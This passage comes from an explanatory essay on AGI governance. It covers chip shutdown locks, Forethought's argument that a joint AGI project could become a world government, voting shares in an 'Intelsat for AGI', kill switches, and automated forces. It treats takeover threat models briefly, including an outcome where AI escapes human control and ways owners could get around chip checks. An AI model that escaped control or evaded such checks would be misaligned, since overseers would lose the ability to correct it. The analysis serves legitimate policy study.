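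4. The country can't replace its chips or remove the locks in time, so it gives in.

Trade sanctions need many governments to cooperate and can take years to hurt. A chip shutdown could take effect at the next missed permit.

The lock on the chips is the weakest point, because the target government would have the chips in its own buildings. Scher and colleagues say that methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and that owners could probably get around them if inspectors didn't know where the chips were. A government could also stockpile unlocked chips before it came to depend on locked ones.

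The danger also depends on how many governments have to agree to a shutdown. Suppose nine governments each send a coded message to every data centre once a month. If the chips need all nine messages to run, any one government can shut down any other's AI. If they need only four, six governments have to withhold their messages together to force a shutdown. That makes blackmail much harder, but an offender with three loyal allies can keep its chips running.

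### A joint project with the most powerful AI

An agreement to halt AI might lead to a joint project. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their ban once several conditions were met, including a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

The research organisation Forethought has studied where such a project might lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, could turn into a world government without anyone choosing that outcome. The argument has five steps:

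1. A project builds AGI and can make it behave as intended.
2. The project's board has the final say over the AI's written rules, including unclear cases and later changes. It therefore controls the AI and the systems that follow it.
3. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence. This process is known as an intelligence explosion.
4. Unless others stop it quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate every other actor.
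5. The project then decides how much power to give back, for example by publishing its AI or handing it to elected leaders.

Forethought suggests that such a project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build its own army very quickly, or disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It might also get its way through clever strategy alone. Forethought calls these examples speculative.

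The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how well the project can manage without outside suppliers and partners. Nobody yet knows any of these. Forethought claims only that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

The risk that the project becomes a world government also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A national government has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until it shared the AI. Making the project international would add checks inside it, but those threats would work less well against a group of governments, which would have more military power, fewer potential enemies outside it, and possibly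 the whole chip supply chain.

Forethought presents the note as unfinished work from a line of research it doesn't plan to continue. The note describes other possible outcomes, including one where bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up, and another where AI escapes human control. Forethought adds that other considerations in designing a project might outweigh the risk of an accidental world government.

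The argument looks weakest at the step from superintelligence to domination. Even with designs for better weapons, a project would need factories, raw materials and time to build an army, and nuclear-armed states could threaten it in the meantime. It might avoid these obstacles by hacking or persuasion. Otherwise, its success would depend heavily on whether its rivals were close enough behind to respond.

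### How closely do rivals follow?

In late 2026 the leaders' advantage was small. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on an index of general ability, and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were a few months behind closed models. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

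Open-weight models lagged further behind closed ones in hacking, which matters more for military power. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. AISI, the institute that made that estimate, describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed systems before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards.

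At the present pace of progress, these lags make a decisive lead less likely, since a country a few months behind is far from helpless. An intelligence explosion could change that. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader's AI makes research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old speed, so the gap in ability is ten times as large.

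The published figures also leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

A joint project would also change who the rivals are. Today each leading American company competes with the other two. If their government joined a project that banned all other frontier training in member countries, the project's nearest rival would probably be Chinese. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Rivals couldn't distil the project's best models if it kept them to itself. The small leads of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how large a joint project's lead would be.

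### Who could outvote whom?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The proposal's main safeguard is to divide control of the project before it has a large lead. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a few big decisions.

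The original Intelsat worked in a similar way. Under its interim agreements of 1964, the United States had 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the threshold for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

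The AGI project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership. The United States would own 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves another 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, mainly those that don't train frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes.

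An ordinary decision would need a simple majority. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Major decisions include the AI's basic rules, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The table assumes that every share carries a vote.

| Coalition | Votes (%) | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
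|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | Can pass or block | Can only block |
| United States and all other founders | 67 | Can pass or block | Can pass, by a third of a point |
| United States and all non-founders | 85 | Can pass or block | Can only block, since eight founders are missing |
| Everyone except the United States | 48 | Can do neither | Can only block |
| Any four founders without the United States | Under 15 | Can do neither | Can only block, under the founders' rule |
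| All non-founders | 33 | Can do neither | Can do neither, by a third of a point |

The founders' rule provides most of the restraint on the United States, but the draft treaty at the end of the same note omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that wording, the United States could pass a major decision over the opposition of all eight of its closest partners if it won just under 15 points from other countries.

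The fact that companies' shares carry no vote could matter even more. Suppose *n* per cent of all shares carry no vote and the count ignores them. The United States, with 52 per cent of all shares, would then have a fraction of the count equal to 52 ÷ (100 − *n*), which reaches two-thirds when *n* is 22. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the count and could make major decisions alone under the draft treaty.

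Unsold shares would have the same effect. If only the founders could vote at the start, the United States would have about 78 per cent of the vote while the project was writing its AI's first rules. If unsold shares counted too, the United States would need almost all of its partners' 15 points to pass a measure, and any founder with more than a third of a point could block it. A workable treaty would have to specify whether unsold shares count.

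Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself under either method. The five permanent members of the Security Council have the same protection.

### Could the project's AI go to war?

The draft treaty has no rules on armed forces. The plan's stated aims include preventing "destructive or destabilising applications" of AI, and the treaty requires that models be unable to help "rogue actors" carry out catastrophic plans, such as plans for biological weapons. But it doesn't stop member governments from using the AI for weapons design, intelligence or war planning. The treaty's list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not using a deployed model in a military operation. The United States could apparently approve such an operation with its own 52 per cent of the vote.

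Outsiders' main protection is a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its soil. The draft lists this promise among the benefits for countries in good standing. A country loses that standing if it attacks a member, including by hacking, or if it uses more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without permission. It would then apparently lose this protection too, just when it had most reason to fear the project. Members would decide whether a country was in good standing, and the draft provides no court for appeals.

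Intelsat largely avoided these problems because armed forces set up separate satellite systems for their secret communications. Military and civilian uses of AGI would be harder to separate, since the same model could plan a relief operation or an invasion.

### What would stop the United States from taking over?

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and Forethought acknowledges that the country might seize it once AGI exists. The plan includes several defences against this.

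Under Forethought's proposal, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, "if technically feasible". Decrypting them would take six of the nine founders, so the United States could not do it alone. But the model has to be in usable form while it runs, so soldiers who seized a working data centre might be able to copy it. Six of the other eight founders could also decrypt the weights without the United States, which might make Washington reluctant to accept the scheme.

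Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. A government planning a seizure would try to disconnect the switches first, so its partners would need to act within minutes or hours. The plan doesn't specify whether one founder could shut everything down alone. That power would let any founder blackmail the rest, but if several had to agree, the United States could prevent a shutdown by winning over or delaying only some of them.

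The partners would keep the other half of the computing power, and they could stop supplying chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands has particular influence because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories can't currently replace. But stopping supplies wouldn't affect chips that are already running. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

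American law might help with a takeover. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept contracts for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, thinks these powers might be enough to create a near-monopoly on frontier training without formally nationalising any company, though lawyers dispute how far they reach.

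The treaty would also expire, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members made a similar promise in their interim agreements and kept it. The new agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent. But in 1964 people expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. In an intelligence explosion the American lead might grow instead, and five years would be more than enough time to make it permanent. Forethought's 2025 report left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage, and it isn't clear that any of the later safeguards would make that possible.

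### What would frightened outsiders do?

Forethought expects that the prospect of a world government would make outsiders more likely to take drastic action. They might steal the model's weights, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. An attack would make most sense before the project finished, since it might be impossible afterwards. Spreading the data centres across nine countries would give an attacker more targets, but the attacker would also have to fight more countries.

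Hastings-Woodhouse raises the same problem for a purely American project. Its leaders should plan for sabotage and military threats as it nears completion, and should find a non-violent way to use their advantage that leaves adversaries their sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this may be impossible, in which case the project should prioritize diplomacy.

The Intelsat plan offers outsiders cheap access to AI and a share of the profits in return for their acceptance. It reserves 10 per cent of the project for countries, with half divided equally and half by population. China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would get slightly under 1 per cent of the project. It could join and buy more, but even if it bought all 23 per cent on offer, it would still need other countries' votes to block a major decision. That is a poor exchange for giving up the world's second-strongest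 AI industry, unless Chinese leaders expect to lose the race anyway.

Forethought would exclude China and most other countries from the founding group partly because the United States would probably refuse an equal vote for all. It also argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while including the whole world adds only about one more. That argument does little to reassure a government that would be subject to the project's power without a vote, though it may fairly measure how many moral views the project would reflect.

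### Forces that no state has to lend

Governments have kept control of shared forces mainly by deciding whether to send troops. Automated forces could remove this check:

1. Members build or buy drones, robots and hacking systems for a control body, because machines are cheaper than soldiers and nobody's children die.
2. The body owns these forces itself, so a government that objects to an operation has nothing to call home.
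3. The machines follow their commander's orders, so no officer can refuse as Mike Jackson did at Pristina.
4. The body pays for repairs and replacements from its own income, so members can't stop it by cutting its budget either.

Suppose ten governments each lend a hundred drones to a joint operation. If four of them object, they can withdraw their drones and leave the operation with six hundred. They would give up this check if they let the control body own all one thousand. The allies of Athens made a similar mistake when they paid money instead of supplying ships.

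The body would find it hardest to become independent of its members' territory. Drones need factories, fuel, airfields and spare parts, and all of these are in countries whose governments could cut off access. But a body with enough income could spread them across several friendly countries, and hacking needs hardly any of them. A joint AGI project would be more likely than an inspectorate to have its own income, because it would sell access to its AI.

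Automated forces could still require national consent. Governments could lend machines but keep the activation codes, much as the United States does with its nuclear bombs in Europe. Engineers could also build national limits into the software, so that a drone could not fly a mission its home government had not approved. If such limits worked, they might be more reliable than human officers, but whoever controlled the software updates could remove them. As a related safeguard, the Intelsat plan says the AI's basic rules should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person.

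### Would a national or private project be safer?

Supporters of an international project argue that the alternatives are worse. In a purely American project, one government would control the AI, and its leader might use it to become a dictator. In an international project, each partner would fear losing power to the others, so it would have reason to insist on checks. Forethought adds that few leaders of democracies want to rule as autocrats, so a group of them is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give an American project independent auditors, a protected way for staff to object and a board with legal authority to stop training runs, but all of these would depend on a single government respecting its own rules.

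Forethought also distrusts a private monopoly. The company's chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even if that didn't happen, the largest shareholders would hold power over everyone else. But Forethought also considers concentration of power a drawback of its own plan, compared with well-regulated competition among private companies. Involving more governments also means more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets. The 2025 report accepts that centralising AGI development might be both undesirable and avoidable, in which case an Intelsat for AGI would be unnecessary.

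Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal that needs no permanent project. When AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very short compared with the two years governments took to set up Intelsat, which Forethought considers quick.

Under a rival model called open global investment, one or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Supporters say that property law is better tested than any new treaty body, and that a rival government with a stake in the profits has less reason to sabotage the work. They also argue that ownership would be more equal. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (perfect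 equality) to 1 (one person owns everything), a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, compared with roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings.

Competition among several companies might keep any one of them from getting far enough ahead to dominate, and the near tie among American companies in late 2026 is consistent with this. But a company that slowed down to make its AI safer would lose ground to the others. Governments might also help a single company by blocking its competitors, which would concentrate power again.

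In either version, foreign shareholders would depend on the host government keeping its promise. Data centres abroad and shared shutdown codes could make a seizure harder, but they would have the same weaknesses as in the Intelsat plan. A government that expected AGI to decide the next war would have a strong reason to break its promise, and most of the computing power would probably be within its reach. If it seized the AI, the strongest state would control it, even though wide ownership had kept it away from an international body.
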